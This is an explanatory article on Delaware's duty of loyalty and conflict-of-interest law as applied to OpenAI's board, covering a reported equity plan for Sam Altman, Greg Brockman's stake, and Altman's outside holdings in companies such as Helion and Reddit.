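# Duty of loyalty, self-dealing and conflicts of interest on OpenAI's board

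## What does the duty of loyalty require of OpenAI's directors?

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a Delaware charity, and that charity still heads a much larger business. Its directors and officers owe a duty of loyalty, which means they must put the organisation's interests, and in a charity its purpose, before their own. Critics have asked whether OpenAI's leaders kept to that duty in a reported plan to give shares to the chief executive, Sam Altman, in the outside investments of Altman and other directors, and in the reorganisation of OpenAI's for-profit arm in 2024–25. Delaware's corporation law provides the tests for all three matters.

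### Which board owes loyalty to whom

Before October 2025, one board governed all of OpenAI. According to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024), the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., owned a small management company. Through that company, the nonprofit's board ran a for-profit partnership, in which employees and outside investors held stakes with capped returns, and an operating company, in which Microsoft had a minority share. Investors in the partnership signed an agreement accepting that the board would govern it in line with the charity's purposes. On this account, the directors owed their duties to the nonprofit in light of those purposes, which its certificate of incorporation describes as developing artificial intelligence technology that will benefit the public.

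Other lawyers, writing in LegalTech News after the board dismissed and then reinstated Altman in November 2023, doubted that directors could pursue the interests of "all of humanity" to the exclusion of the for-profit subsidiary's investors and employees. Their doubt has some force against OpenAI's charter, a public statement of principles that declares a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, because humanity is not a client that a court can easily identify. It has less force against the certificate, because a director of a charity owes loyalty to the charity, and buying into its subsidiary does not make people beneficiaries of the charity.

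The restructuring of October 2025 created a second board. OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, took over the business, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which holds stock in the PBC and appoints its directors. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, the PBC's board must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate. The nonprofit's directors owe loyalty to the charity and its purpose, and the PBC's directors owe it to the PBC and its stockholders, so a dual director, who sits on both boards, owes both duties.

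### Loyalty, care and the Pepsi case

*Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note on Delaware law, starts from the premise that directors control money other people have put at risk. Two main duties follow. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to decide for the organisation's sake. For example, a board may breach the duty of care by buying a company without looking at its accounts. If a director steers the purchase towards a company she owns, she may breach the duty of loyalty however closely she read the accounts.

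Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation*, a corporation's certificate of incorporation may free its directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyalty, acts in bad faith or deals that brought them an improper personal benefit. Anyone suing a director therefore has good reason to look for a conflict of interest.

The classic statement of the duty is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Guth v. Loft, Inc.* (1939). Charles Guth was president of Loft, a chain of stores with soda fountains. In 1931, annoyed that Coca-Cola would not give Loft a wholesaler's discount, he looked for another cola. The company that made Pepsi-Cola had just gone bankrupt, and its leading figure offered Guth a large stake in a new company that would own the formula and trademark. Guth took the stake for himself and built the business with Loft's money and staff.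 He argued that the offer had come to him personally. The court required Guth to prove this, found that he had not, and let Loft claim the stake.

Guth's case also supplies the test for a corporate opportunity, a business chance that a director may not take personally. An opportunity belongs to the company if:

- the company can afford it;
- it falls within the company's line of business and offers a practical advantage;
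- the company has an interest in it or a reasonable expectation of getting it; and
- by taking it, the director would set personal interest against the company's.

A director may personally take a business opportunity if it was offered to them as an individual, is not essential to the company, and lies outside the company's interests and expectations, provided they have not used company resources to pursue it. Much of the argument over Altman's outside investments is about whether they meet these conditions.

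Under the rule applied in Guth's case, the court treats a disloyal director as holding any gain from the disloyalty in trust for the company, which can claim it even if the company lost nothing. The judges reasoned that directors would not be tempted to seek such profits if they could never keep them.

### How a Delaware court works through a conflict

Delaware judges distinguish the standard of conduct, which is how directors should behave, from the standard of review, which is how closely a court will examine what they did. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* takes this distinction from the 2013 Trados case. Most of the practical law of conflicts concerns the standard of review, and section 144 of the corporation statute, which Delaware's legislature rewrote in 2025, now governs how courts arrive at it. The current text is in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter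 IV. Directors and Officers*.

**Interest.** The court first asks whether a director was a party to the deal or had a material interest in it. A material interest is a benefit that the corporation or its stockholders generally do not share, and that "would reasonably be expected to impair the objectivity of the director's judgment". Avoiding a loss counts as a benefit. A director can also be conflicted through a family, financial, professional or employment relationship with someone who has such an interest. The fact that an interested person nominated or voted for a director is not, by itself, evidence of a conflict.

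**Approval and disclosure.** Section 144 offers three safe harbours for a deal with a director or officer, or with a business in which one of them has a stake or holds a position.

1. A majority of the disinterested directors then serving on the board, or on a committee of it, approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. All members of that body must know the material facts about the conflict and the deal, including any part the interested person played in starting or negotiating it. If most of the board is conflicted, the decision must go to a committee of at least two directors whom the board has found to be disinterested.
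2. A majority of the votes cast by disinterested stockholders favour the deal, and those stockholders are informed and free from coercion.
3. The deal is fair to the corporation and its stockholders.

The protection does not require recusal. An interested director may count towards the quorum, attend the meeting and even vote without losing it, provided that enough disinterested directors vote in favour. Leaving the room is still prudent because it makes good faith easier to prove, but it does not make up for a fact that the other directors never learned.

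**Standard of review.** Courts have traditionally applied the business judgment rule to decisions made by disinterested, informed directors, and left those decisions alone. Otherwise, the conflicted side has to prove entire fairness. That test comes from *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), and the Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) restates it in two parts. These are fair dealing, which concerns how the parties negotiated and approved the transaction, and fair price, which concerns what the company paid or received. The amended section 144 does not define "fair", so *Weinberger*'s two parts remain the natural guide to its third safe harbour.

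If the deal fails the court's review, the court can undo it. Where that is impractical, it can award rescissory damages, which are meant to put the company where it would have been if the court had undone the deal. The court can also take the director's gain, as it did with Guth's stake in Pepsi.

### What the 2025 amendment changed

Lawyers had long disagreed about how much the old section 144 did. Rohrbacher, Zeberkiewicz and Uebler (2020) argued in *Finding Safe Harbor* that it only removed a company's power under the common law to cancel a deal simply because a director was interested, and did not bring the deal under the business judgment rule. The judges in Oberly had read it as also allowing a disinterested committee to bring a deal under that rule.

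Senate Bill 21, the amending act of March 25, 2025, made the dispute moot. If a deal meets any of the three conditions, no court may award damages against a director or officer, or grant equitable relief such as an injunction or rescission, because of the conflict. Stockholders challenged the law under Delaware's constitution, but the Delaware Supreme Court upheld both the bar on relief and the law's retroactive reach in Rutledge v. Clearway Energy on February 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026). The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* notes that the new rules don't apply to any court case already pending on February 17, 2025.

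Rutledge itself concerned controlling stockholders, who have a parallel set of safe harbours. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains that such a stockholder once needed both an independent committee and a vote of the minority to escape fairness review, and now needs only one, unless the deal takes the company private. The court reasoned that the legislature may set the standard of review so long as judges keep their power to hear the claims. That reasoning applies equally to directors' deals. The controlling-stockholder rules also matter to OpenAI directly, because anyone entitled to choose a majority of a board counts as a controller, which on its face describes the nonprofit's position in the PBC.

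The safe harbours have limits. A court may still grant equitable relief if the directors approved a deal in breach of the corporation's certificate or bylaws, or if the deal violates an agreement or order of a governmental authority that binds the corporation. The second limit could matter a good deal for OpenAI, which made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. A transaction that broke a binding commitment of that kind would seem to remain open to challenge even if disinterested directors had properly approved it. Section 144 also does not limit claims that an outsider knowingly helped a director breach the duty.

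### What changes in a charity

Oberly is the leading Delaware case on self-dealing in a charity, and its facts are close to a textbook conflict of interest. The F.M. Kirby Foundation held 15% of Alleghany, and that stake made up 80% of the foundation's assets. Federal tax law required the foundation to cut the holding by 1986. Fred Kirby was president of the foundation's board and also chairman of Alleghany. The foundation's only other directors were his three siblings, who owned large blocks of Alleghany stock. In 1985 the foundation exchanged its Alleghany shares, at market prices, for American Express shares that Alleghany owned.

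Delaware's attorney general challenged the exchange and asked the court to apply trust law, under which a trustee can rarely do business with the trust. If a beneficiary objects, the trustee must show both that the deal was fair and that the beneficiaries agreed to it after full disclosure. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to apply trust law because a founder who sets up a charitable corporation rather than a trust chooses the more flexible rules of corporate law.

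The court was strict about who was conflicted, however. Fred Kirby and one brother had stayed out of Alleghany's vote on the exchange, but the court called their abstention "legally irrelevant" because both men then voted on the foundation's side. Two other siblings held no post at Alleghany, but their shares gave them a reason to favour it. Because no disinterested director was left, the exchange had to pass the entire fairness test.

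It passed. The foundation's lawyer had bargained for weeks and demanded a premium, while Alleghany's bankers insisted on a discount, and the two sides settled at the market price. The judges compared that price with what the foundation could have got elsewhere, and held that anything above the next best alternative was fair. A public sale would have pushed the price down, and a private buyer, barred from reselling for two years, would have wanted a discount. The foundation was not entitled to a share of the $26 million Alleghany saved in tax, and its directors did not need a banker's formal opinion.

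The decision helps conflicted directors of charities, though perhaps less than it seems to. Both blocks of shares had a quoted price, which gave the court a firm measure of their value. There is no comparable measure for control of a technology company or for a stake in an unlisted one.

A charity still differs from other corporations in two ways. The first is the object of loyalty. The people who control a charity have, in the court's words, "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals exceeds the corporation's powers. Approval by disinterested directors would probably not protect the action, because section 144 preserves challenges based on the certificate, which sets out the charity's purpose.

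The other difference is that a charity has no stockholders to approve a deal. In 1991 the court held that section 144 did not directly apply to a corporation without stock, and applied similar standards instead. Rohrbacher (2020) describes a large set of amendments, in force from August 1, 2010, that clarified how the corporation statute applies to corporations without stock. One result is section 114, which extends most of the statute to them and replaces "stockholders" with "members". For nonprofits, it excludes section 144(a)(2), which covers approval by stockholder vote. The 2025 amendment kept stockholder approval under the same number, so the exclusion still applies.

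As written, the amended section 144 applies to OpenAI's nonprofit, but with only two of its three safe harbours: approval by disinterested directors, and fairness. Omitting the third, a members' vote, makes sense. Where a nonprofit's documents do not define its members, the Delaware Code treats the people who elect the board as the members. In a charity whose directors choose their own successors, those people are the directors themselves, so a members' vote would add no separate approval.

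### A worked example

Suppose a company's director owns 30% of a supplier, and the supplier sells the company an asset worth $80 million for $100 million. The company loses $20 million and the supplier's owners gain it, including $6 million for the director. If she also owned 5% of the company, she would bear $1 million of its loss and still gain $5 million overall, so her shares in the company would not remove the conflict.

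| What happened | In a stock corporation such as the PBC | In the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| At least four of the six other directors approve, knowing the material facts | No damages or rescission because of the conflict. The company bears the $20 million loss | Same result, unless the deal breaches the certificate or threatens the charitable purpose |
| Disinterested stockholders approve in an informed, uncoerced vote | Same protection | Not available |
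| Neither group approves, or the director hides a material fact | The defendants must prove fairness, and the price probably defeats them | Same test |

In the first row, the company loses $20 million and has no claim arising from the conflict, but the directors' protection depends on how they reached their decision. If they relied on a careful valuation that turned out to be wrong, they are protected. If they knew the asset was worth $80 million and approved the price as a favour to a colleague, they did not act in good faith. If they spent $100 million without asking anyone what the asset was worth, a court could well find gross negligence. And if the conflicted director had an $80 million appraisal and did not disclose it, the others did not know the material facts, so their vote does not protect anyone.

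In the last row, the defendants' best argument is the reasoning in Oberly about alternatives. If every other seller wanted $105 million for an equivalent asset, $100 million might be a fair price. If the company could have bought one elsewhere for $80 million, the court could rescind the sale, ordering the supplier to take the asset back and return the money. If the company had already built the asset into its products, the court would award damages instead, about $20 million if the asset's value had not changed. Alternatively, the company could claim the director's $6 million gain under the rule in Guth. The two sums overlap because her gain came out of the company's loss.

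### Who can sue

The attorney general, who represents a charity's beneficiaries, is the main enforcer of its directors' duty of loyalty. If the attorney general does not challenge a deal in which directors have a personal interest, the Delaware Supreme Court treats the silence as ratification on the beneficiaries' behalf. The attorney general in Oberly protested that this left the public to depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court replied that even a complete ban on self-dealing would need the same official to enforce it. That is true, but it leaves the problem of limited budgets unsolved. Aprill and colleagues worried about this problem in OpenAI's case, where thinly funded regulators face people with billions of dollars at stake.

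Fellow directors have a narrower right to challenge a director's conduct. When Fred Kirby removed his siblings from the foundation's board, the court accepted that they could ask it to review his conduct as a fiduciary. But it would consider only whether he had harmed the foundation and its beneficiaries or personally benefited himself and his family, not the siblings' loss of their seats. The siblings lost the case.

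Stockholders of the PBC can bring ordinary loyalty claims, usually on the company's behalf. To claim that the board failed to balance profit against the public benefit, plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. Members of the public cannot sue on that ground, because the Delaware Code gives them no claim on the directors merely for having an interest in the public benefit.

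Donors usually have no standing either. A gift to a charitable corporation belongs to it outright, and the donor keeps no interest that a court could protect. A donor's hopes also don't bind the board. The Kirby siblings relied on a letter in which their father, who had left the foundation its Alleghany stock, wished for the family to go on managing it. The court gave the letter no legal weight because he could have written the wish into the foundation's governing documents and had not. A donor who attached enforceable conditions to a gift has a stronger case, and Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, sued over what his donations had been for.

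## Would giving Sam Altman shares in OpenAI be self-dealing?

Giving Altman shares would be self-dealing in the broad sense, because he is a director as well as chief executive and would receive a benefit that OpenAI does not share. The same is true of paying a salary to any chief executive who sits on the board. Whether a grant breached the duty of loyalty would depend on who approved it, what they knew and how much power Altman had over them. OpenAI has not granted him shares so far, though unnamed insiders described a plan to do so to reporters in September 2024.

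### The reports and the denials

Reuters' *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say* (2024) broke the news that Altman was to receive shares for the first time, in a for-profit company that the nonprofit would no longer control. Reuters could not establish how many shares he would receive. A Bloomberg story in The Irish Times (2024) put the stake at 7%, but said that the parties were still negotiating and that he might not receive it.

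Altman told staff at a meeting that there was no plan to give him a "giant equity stake" and added, "There are no current plans here," according to a CNBC report cited in *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said directors had discussed whether paying Altman in equity would help the company and its mission, but had not discussed specific figures or made any decisions.

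These statements conflict with the reports mainly over the 7%. Taylor confirmed that the board had talked about equity, and Altman spoke only of current plans. The two accounts of the 7% could both be true if investors or executives had suggested the number without taking it to the board. According to a source in *Why investors want startup founders to own equity* (Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff, 2024), investors were "pushing hard" for Altman to hold a stake and he was resisting. When OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, it said that he would get no stake in the new company (*OpenAI says CEO Altman will not get a stake*, Sophia, 2025).

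A 7% stake was worth about $10.5 billion at the valuation of about $150 billion then under discussion. OpenAI (2026) announced a valuation of $852 billion after its March 2026 funding round, which would make 7% worth about $59.6 billion before dilution. Funding rounds normally dilute existing holders by creating new shares. The March round raised $122 billion, or 14.3% of the new valuation. If all of that money bought new shares, the round would have reduced a 7% stake to 6%, worth about $51 billion, and any earlier rounds would have reduced it further.

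### What Altman already holds

In 2023 Altman told a Senate hearing, "I have no equity in OpenAI." Testifying in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, he confirmed that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he once ran, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Tech Brew reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested Altman had misled the Senate. Altman's lawyers later filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" during the cross-examination.

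Altman's Senate answer fits what he says about shares in his own name, but it left out the Y Combinator holding. For the duty of loyalty, the size of that holding matters more than the wording of the answer, because section 144 counts only material interests. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) quotes Altman calling the holding a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure". A sliver of OpenAI could still be worth a lot of money. For example, at a valuation of $852 billion, a 0.01% interest would be worth about $85 million.

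### The 2019 rule and Greg Brockman's stake

OpenAI anticipated this problem when it set up its for-profit partnership in March 2019. It announced that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of the partnership's investors might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, including decisions on payouts to investors and employees.

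Altman has said that one reason he took no shares was that the board needed a majority of disinterested directors, according to Reuters. This only partly explains his decision, because the rule let some directors hold stakes. Four members of the nine-member board of 2024 could have held them, and Altman could have been one of the four if he had stayed out of the votes the rule covered.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, did take a stake. He testified in May 2026 that it was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). At the March valuation, that is about 3.5% of the company, half the stake described for Altman in the 2024 reports. Musk's lawyer, Molo, confronted Brockman with a 2017 journal entry, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and asked why he had not given most of the money to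 the nonprofit.

Musk alleges that Altman and Brockman turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves. OpenAI replies that Musk wants control, resents the company's success since he left and is trying to help his own AI company, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). That reply concerns Musk's motives, not whether Brockman's stake was proper. The 2019 rule allowed the stake, so holding it does not by itself show disloyalty. The harder question is whether Brockman, who sat on the board until November 2023, voted on matters from which the rule excluded him, which cannot be determined from the size of his fortune.

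### When a board may set the pay

Delaware judges rarely second-guess what a board pays its chief executive. Even when striking down Musk's pay at Tesla in *Richard J. Tornetta v. Elon Musk et al*, McCormick (2024) called such pay decisions "the quintessential business determination". If OpenAI's nine directors had considered shares for Altman, and the other eight had been disinterested, the votes of five of those eight would satisfy the current section 144, provided the five knew the material facts and acted in good faith.

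Courts are much less trusting when people set their own pay. In *In re Investors Bancorp* (2017), directors made awards to themselves under a share plan that stockholders had approved with only general limits. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors would have to prove those awards fair. A controller who in effect sets their own pay through a compliant board faces the same burden, unless one of the statutory safe harbours applies. Altman's critics would therefore want to show that he controls OpenAI, and their best evidence is his return within five days of the board dismissing him in November 2023.

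### Is Altman a controller?

The Tesla case is the obvious comparison. In 2018 Tesla's board offered Musk options over 12% of the company's shares, in twelve instalments, if Tesla met targets for its market value and for revenue or earnings. The plan could pay up to $55.8 billion. Musk held 21.9% of Tesla, too little to outvote the other shareholders, but Delaware's case law allowed a court to find control in two other ways. A person might have general control, if their votes and managerial power together gave them as much control as a majority of the votes would. They might also control one particular transaction, by dominating the directors who handled it.

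McCormick relied on the second theory. Musk proposed the size and structure of his own award and repeatedly changed the timetable. The chair of the compensation committee, who had known him for 15 years, testified, "We were not on different sides of things." The stockholders had approved the plan, but the company had wrongly described key directors as independent, so the vote did not shift the burden of proof. Tesla's directors failed to prove that the plan was fair, and McCormick rescinded it.

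The Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay plan on December 19, 2025. It held that rescission was the wrong remedy, awarded $1 in nominal damages and did not decide whether the plan was fair, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025). The court said the justices had "varying views" on liability (quoted in Morris James, 2026). Bell, Kristy and Grasso note in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission* that the court also left many questions about controlling stockholders unanswered. It therefore neither approved nor rejected McCormick's reasoning on control.

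By then the legislature had changed the test. As Faegre Drinker (2026) summarise it, a controlling stockholder under section 144 is someone who:

- holds a majority of the votes;
- has the right to choose a majority of the board; or
- holds at least a third of the votes and has enough managerial authority to wield the same power as a majority holder.

*Influence Without Control* (2026) argues that planners can now settle in advance who has control, which judges used to decide afterwards. Pollman and Will (2025) want Delaware to stop treating control of a single transaction as a separate concept, and describe this as one aim of the new definition. But some law professors have claimed that the statute leaves the earlier case law on control untouched, a claim that *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025) calls "jaw-dropping".

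| Evidence of control | Musk at Tesla, 2018 | Altman at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Voting shares | 21.9% | None held directly |
| Position | Chief executive, chair and founder | Chief executive, director and co-founder |
| Relations with the board | Long personal and business ties to the directors who negotiated his pay | Three of the four directors who dismissed him in 2023 left when he returned |
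| Part in setting the award | Proposed the terms and drove the timing | No award to examine |

Under the new definition, Altman is not a controlling stockholder, and a 7% stake would not make him one. The nonprofit chooses the PBC's directors, and he has far less than a third of the votes. The older tests would also be hard to meet. McCormick lists cases in which holders of less than 15% counted as controllers, or plausibly might, but all of them owned stock in the company.

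The board gave way and let Altman return in 2023 because employees and investors sided with him, and directors who remember that leverage may hesitate to refuse him anything. The episode is better evidence about the directors' independence than about whether Altman controls OpenAI, because someone with full control would not have been fired. Influence over whether he keeps his job is also not the same as influence over his pay. If a court found that too many directors were beholden to Altman, their approval would not satisfy section 144, whether or not he was a controller. McCormick noted in a footnote that the facts making Musk a controller also supported a finding that most of Tesla's board lacked independence. A court would need similar evidence about each of OpenAI's directors.

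### Whether the price could be fair

If a grant had to pass the fairness test, its size would be the first difficulty. Tesla's plan had a fair value of only $2.6 billion when the board granted it, because Musk would get nothing unless the company grew enormously. An unconditional grant of 7% of OpenAI in 2024 would have been worth four times as much on the first day. Conditions on growth or length of service would have lowered that figure, but nobody reported any terms.

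The defence would cite the stakes of other founders. Goldman and colleagues quote a pay consultant who put the median stake at about 6.5% for male founders whose companies had raised over $90 million. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because founders usually get their shares when a company is worth little, and their percentage then shrinks. Altman would have received his after nine years, when other people's money and work had already made the company valuable.

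McCormick's sharpest criticism of Tesla's board was that it never asked whether it needed the plan to keep Musk, who already owned a fifth of the company and had no intention of leaving. OpenAI's board would have a stronger case in one respect, because Altman has almost no financial reason to make OpenAI's shares rise, so equity would change his incentives more than it changed Musk's. But he had run the company for years without equity and told the Senate, "I do this because I love it." A board that paid $10.5 billion to retain him would have to explain why he might otherwise leave.

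### The federal tax on excess benefits

Section 4958 of the Internal Revenue Code separately limits what a public charity's "disqualified persons" can receive. These are people who were able to exercise substantial influence over the charity at any time in the previous five years, and they automatically include chief executives and voting directors. If such a person receives more than the value of what they give in return, including their work, they owe a tax of 25% of the surplus, which is called an excess benefit. They owe a further 200% if they do not repay the surplus with interest in time. Managers who knowingly approve the deal owe 10% of the surplus, up to $20,000 for each transaction.

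Suppose Altman had received shares worth $10.5 billion and reasonable pay for his work was $4.5 billion. He would have to repay the $6 billion excess and owe $1.5 billion in tax. If he did not repay the excess, he would owe another $12 billion.

Altman's shares would come from the PBC rather than the charity, but Treasury regulations also count benefits that a charity provides through an entity it controls. A charity controls a company with stock if it owns more than half of that stock, by vote or by value. The nonprofit owns well under half by value. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) put its holding at about $130 billion, roughly a quarter of the PBC. Its share of the vote is less clear, because it can appoint the PBC's directors. If that power amounts to owning most of the votes, section 4958 would apply to a grant of shares to Altman.

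A charity can shift the burden of proof to the tax authorities if a body free of conflicts of interest approves the pay in advance, relies on data about comparable pay and records its reasons at the time. Unlike section 144, the tax regulations also require recusal, so Altman could answer the body's questions but would have to leave before it debated and voted.

### Is OpenAI better off if Altman owns nothing?

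Investors usually want a chief executive to own shares, and one venture capitalist told Goldman and colleagues that he would normally worry about one who did not. But aligning Altman's interests with investors' could create a conflict at OpenAI, because he sits on the boards of both the PBC and the nonprofit, and the nonprofit's purpose may call for decisions that cost investors money. If he owned 7% of the company at the 2026 valuation, delaying a product on safety grounds would cost him about $6 billion if it lowered the share price by 10%. Tracy Barba, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, warned in the same article that investors and company leaders may come to put financial returns ahead of the long-term effects on society.

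Owning no shares has a drawback too, because a chief executive without them may have more to gain elsewhere. If Altman held shares in OpenAI, he would be less tempted to favour a supplier he part-owned, because he would bear some of the cost to OpenAI. The temptation would disappear only if his percentage stake in OpenAI were at least as large as his stake in the supplier.

In an interview that Vanity Fair published in October 2026, Altman said he wished he had just taken the stock, and described having no equity as "this big trust-destroying thing", because most people do not think about the world that way, as Dina reports. The Irish Times had already noted in 2024 that he sometimes wished he had taken shares so that people would stop asking. He may be right that a conventional stake would have made his motives easier to understand, but it would also have given him a large personal interest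 in the profits that the nonprofit's board must be willing to sacrifice. Without that stake, his largest financial interests are in other companies, some of which do business with OpenAI.

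## Do the outside interests of Altman and other directors breach the duty?

Owning part of a company that does business with OpenAI does not breach the duty of loyalty. A director breaches it by hiding the interest from the board, by steering OpenAI into a deal to benefit that interest, or by taking an opportunity that belonged to OpenAI. Nobody has proved in court that Altman or any other director did any of these things. The most serious questions concern Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company of which Altman owns about a third. He stayed out of OpenAI's formal decisions on Helion, but he brought the company to OpenAI and argued for it.

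### What the 2023 board did not know

When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid". Directors were uneasy about how little they knew of his startup investments, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). Some who voted to remove him felt unable to judge how he might gain from deals he was making for OpenAI. What directors knew matters because section 144 protects their approval only if it was informed.

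Helen Toner, one of those directors, later gave the example that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while claiming to be "an independent board member with no financial interest in the company". Entrepreneur reported that the $175 million fund was for early-stage AI companies and that its website said OpenAI itself was not an investor. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman gave up control of the fund in April 2024.

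At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Altman said he had "temporarily held" the role of general partner, the person or firm that runs a fund (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He said this was for tax reasons, because he was the only executive without equity in OpenAI. He also said he never received any money from the fund.

If that is right, he had legal control without personal profit, and a court might not consider his interest material. If he had kept the profits, the fund would have looked much more like Guth's stake in Pepsi, because it carried OpenAI's name. But his explanation does not answer Toner's complaint that he failed to tell the board. He told the jury there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco, in *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’*

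The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for a committee of the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary does not mention the Startup Fund or his other investments. OpenAI announced a stronger conflict of interest policy at the same time, and the new board created an audit committee to review conflicts, but OpenAI has not published the details of either.

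### Nine companies that dealt with OpenAI

On May 12, 2026, Musk's lawyer Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) gives the main values as of December 31, 2025. Altman's stakes in Helion, Stripe, Retro Biosciences and the chipmaker Cerebras were worth about $2.5 billion in total, with Helion making up almost two-thirds of that. The list also included Reddit, whose shares Altman had sold by then, and four smaller companies: Lattice, Humane, Software Applications and Formation Bio.

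The total measures what Altman owned, not what he gained from OpenAI's business. A contract with OpenAI may add little to the value of an established company such as Stripe but a lot to the value of Helion, which has no revenue.

| Company | Altman's interest | OpenAI's role | Who approved the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion | About a third, worth $1.65 billion | Obtained rights to buy future power in 2024 and 2026 | Altman says he was recused. Approvers not reported |
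| Reddit | More than $600 million when it listed in 2024 | Made a $200 million data deal | The board was to approve the final terms, according to Altman |
| Stripe, financial software | $633 million | Business partner | Not reported |
| Retro Biosciences, anti-ageing drugs | $258 million | Business partner | Not reported |
| Cerebras, AI chips | $3.2 million | Made a $10 billion computing deal | Not reported |
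| Merge Labs, brain–computer interfaces | Board seat, no equity | Investor and research partner | Not reported |

The size of a deal can be a poor guide to the size of the conflict. Altman's Cerebras stake was less than 0.1% of the $4 billion fortune that Forbes attributes to him, so a court could well find it immaterial despite the $10 billion contract. His Helion stake, by contrast, was about 40% of that fortune.

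Recusal is a weaker defense for the Reddit deal because Altman took part in the negotiations. Entities affiliated with him owned 8.7% of Reddit shortly before it went public, according to Fortune's *How much is OpenAI billionaire Sam Altman worth* (2024). If they still held that percentage, their share of a $200 million payment would have been about $17 million before costs, plus any gain from a rise in the share price.

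Molo called this an "obvious conflict". Altman replied that other people were in the room, that the board would approve any final terms, and that this was "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". Recusal usually means staying out of a negotiation, though, and Altman took part in this one. According to GeekWire, he also testified that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about it. If the directors knew about his stake and made that request, section 144 could still protect the deal.

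### The Helion proposal in numbers

According to the Journal's report, Altman proposed that OpenAI put about $500 million into a $1 billion funding round that would value Helion at about $35 billion. Helion was running low on cash and had fallen behind on commitments to demonstrate a breakthrough in energy generation. OpenAI declined to invest.

Helion's previous valuation was $5.4 billion. Suppose the $35 billion included the $1 billion of new money:

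- OpenAI would have owned about 1.4% of Helion.
- The existing shares would have been worth $34 billion, or 6.3 times their previous value.
- Altman's stake would have risen from $1.65 billion to about $10.4 billion.

Altman's gain of about $8.7 billion would have been more than 17 times what OpenAI invested. The gain would have existed only on paper, but he has pledged startup shares as collateral for a line of credit with JPMorgan. If those include Helion shares, a higher valuation could let him borrow more.

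OpenAI's loss would have depended on what Helion was really worth. If the old valuation was right, Helion would have been worth $6.4 billion after the round and OpenAI's shares about $91 million. OpenAI would have overpaid by $409 million, and existing shareholders would have gained that amount, including about $125 million for Altman. If Helion was worth $34 billion before the round, OpenAI would have lost nothing, and Altman's gain would have come from Helion's progress rather than from an overpayment by OpenAI.

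A later price falls between the two. In June 2026 Thrive Capital led an investment that valued Helion at $15.5 billion and Altman's stake at $4.1 billion or more, according to 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese-language summary of American press reports. At that price, the shares offered to OpenAI for $500 million would have been worth roughly $220 million. But Thrive invests in OpenAI and has close ties to Altman, so the price it accepted is imperfect evidence of Helion's value.

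OpenAI may also have helped raise the later price. After declining to invest, it obtained a right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035, and Helion has cited the contract to prospective investors. The contract can increase the value of Altman's stake even though OpenAI has never received any power from Helion.

The contract has a reasonable business case. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of electricity, and a right to buy may cost little if it carries no obligation. Microsoft has separately agreed to buy power from Helion's first commercial plant starting in 2028, so at least one other large customer sees some promise in the technology.

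### What recusal leaves open

Altman told the court that his recusal from Helion matters covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". He said he did not sign the 2024 agreement and was "recused from it on both sides". Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, remembered an earlier proposal for a large energy agreement. She testified that the board knew Altman and Brockman had interests in Helion and that neither man voted, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. She still considered the deal an outlier, because Helion had not shown that it could produce fusion power at scale.

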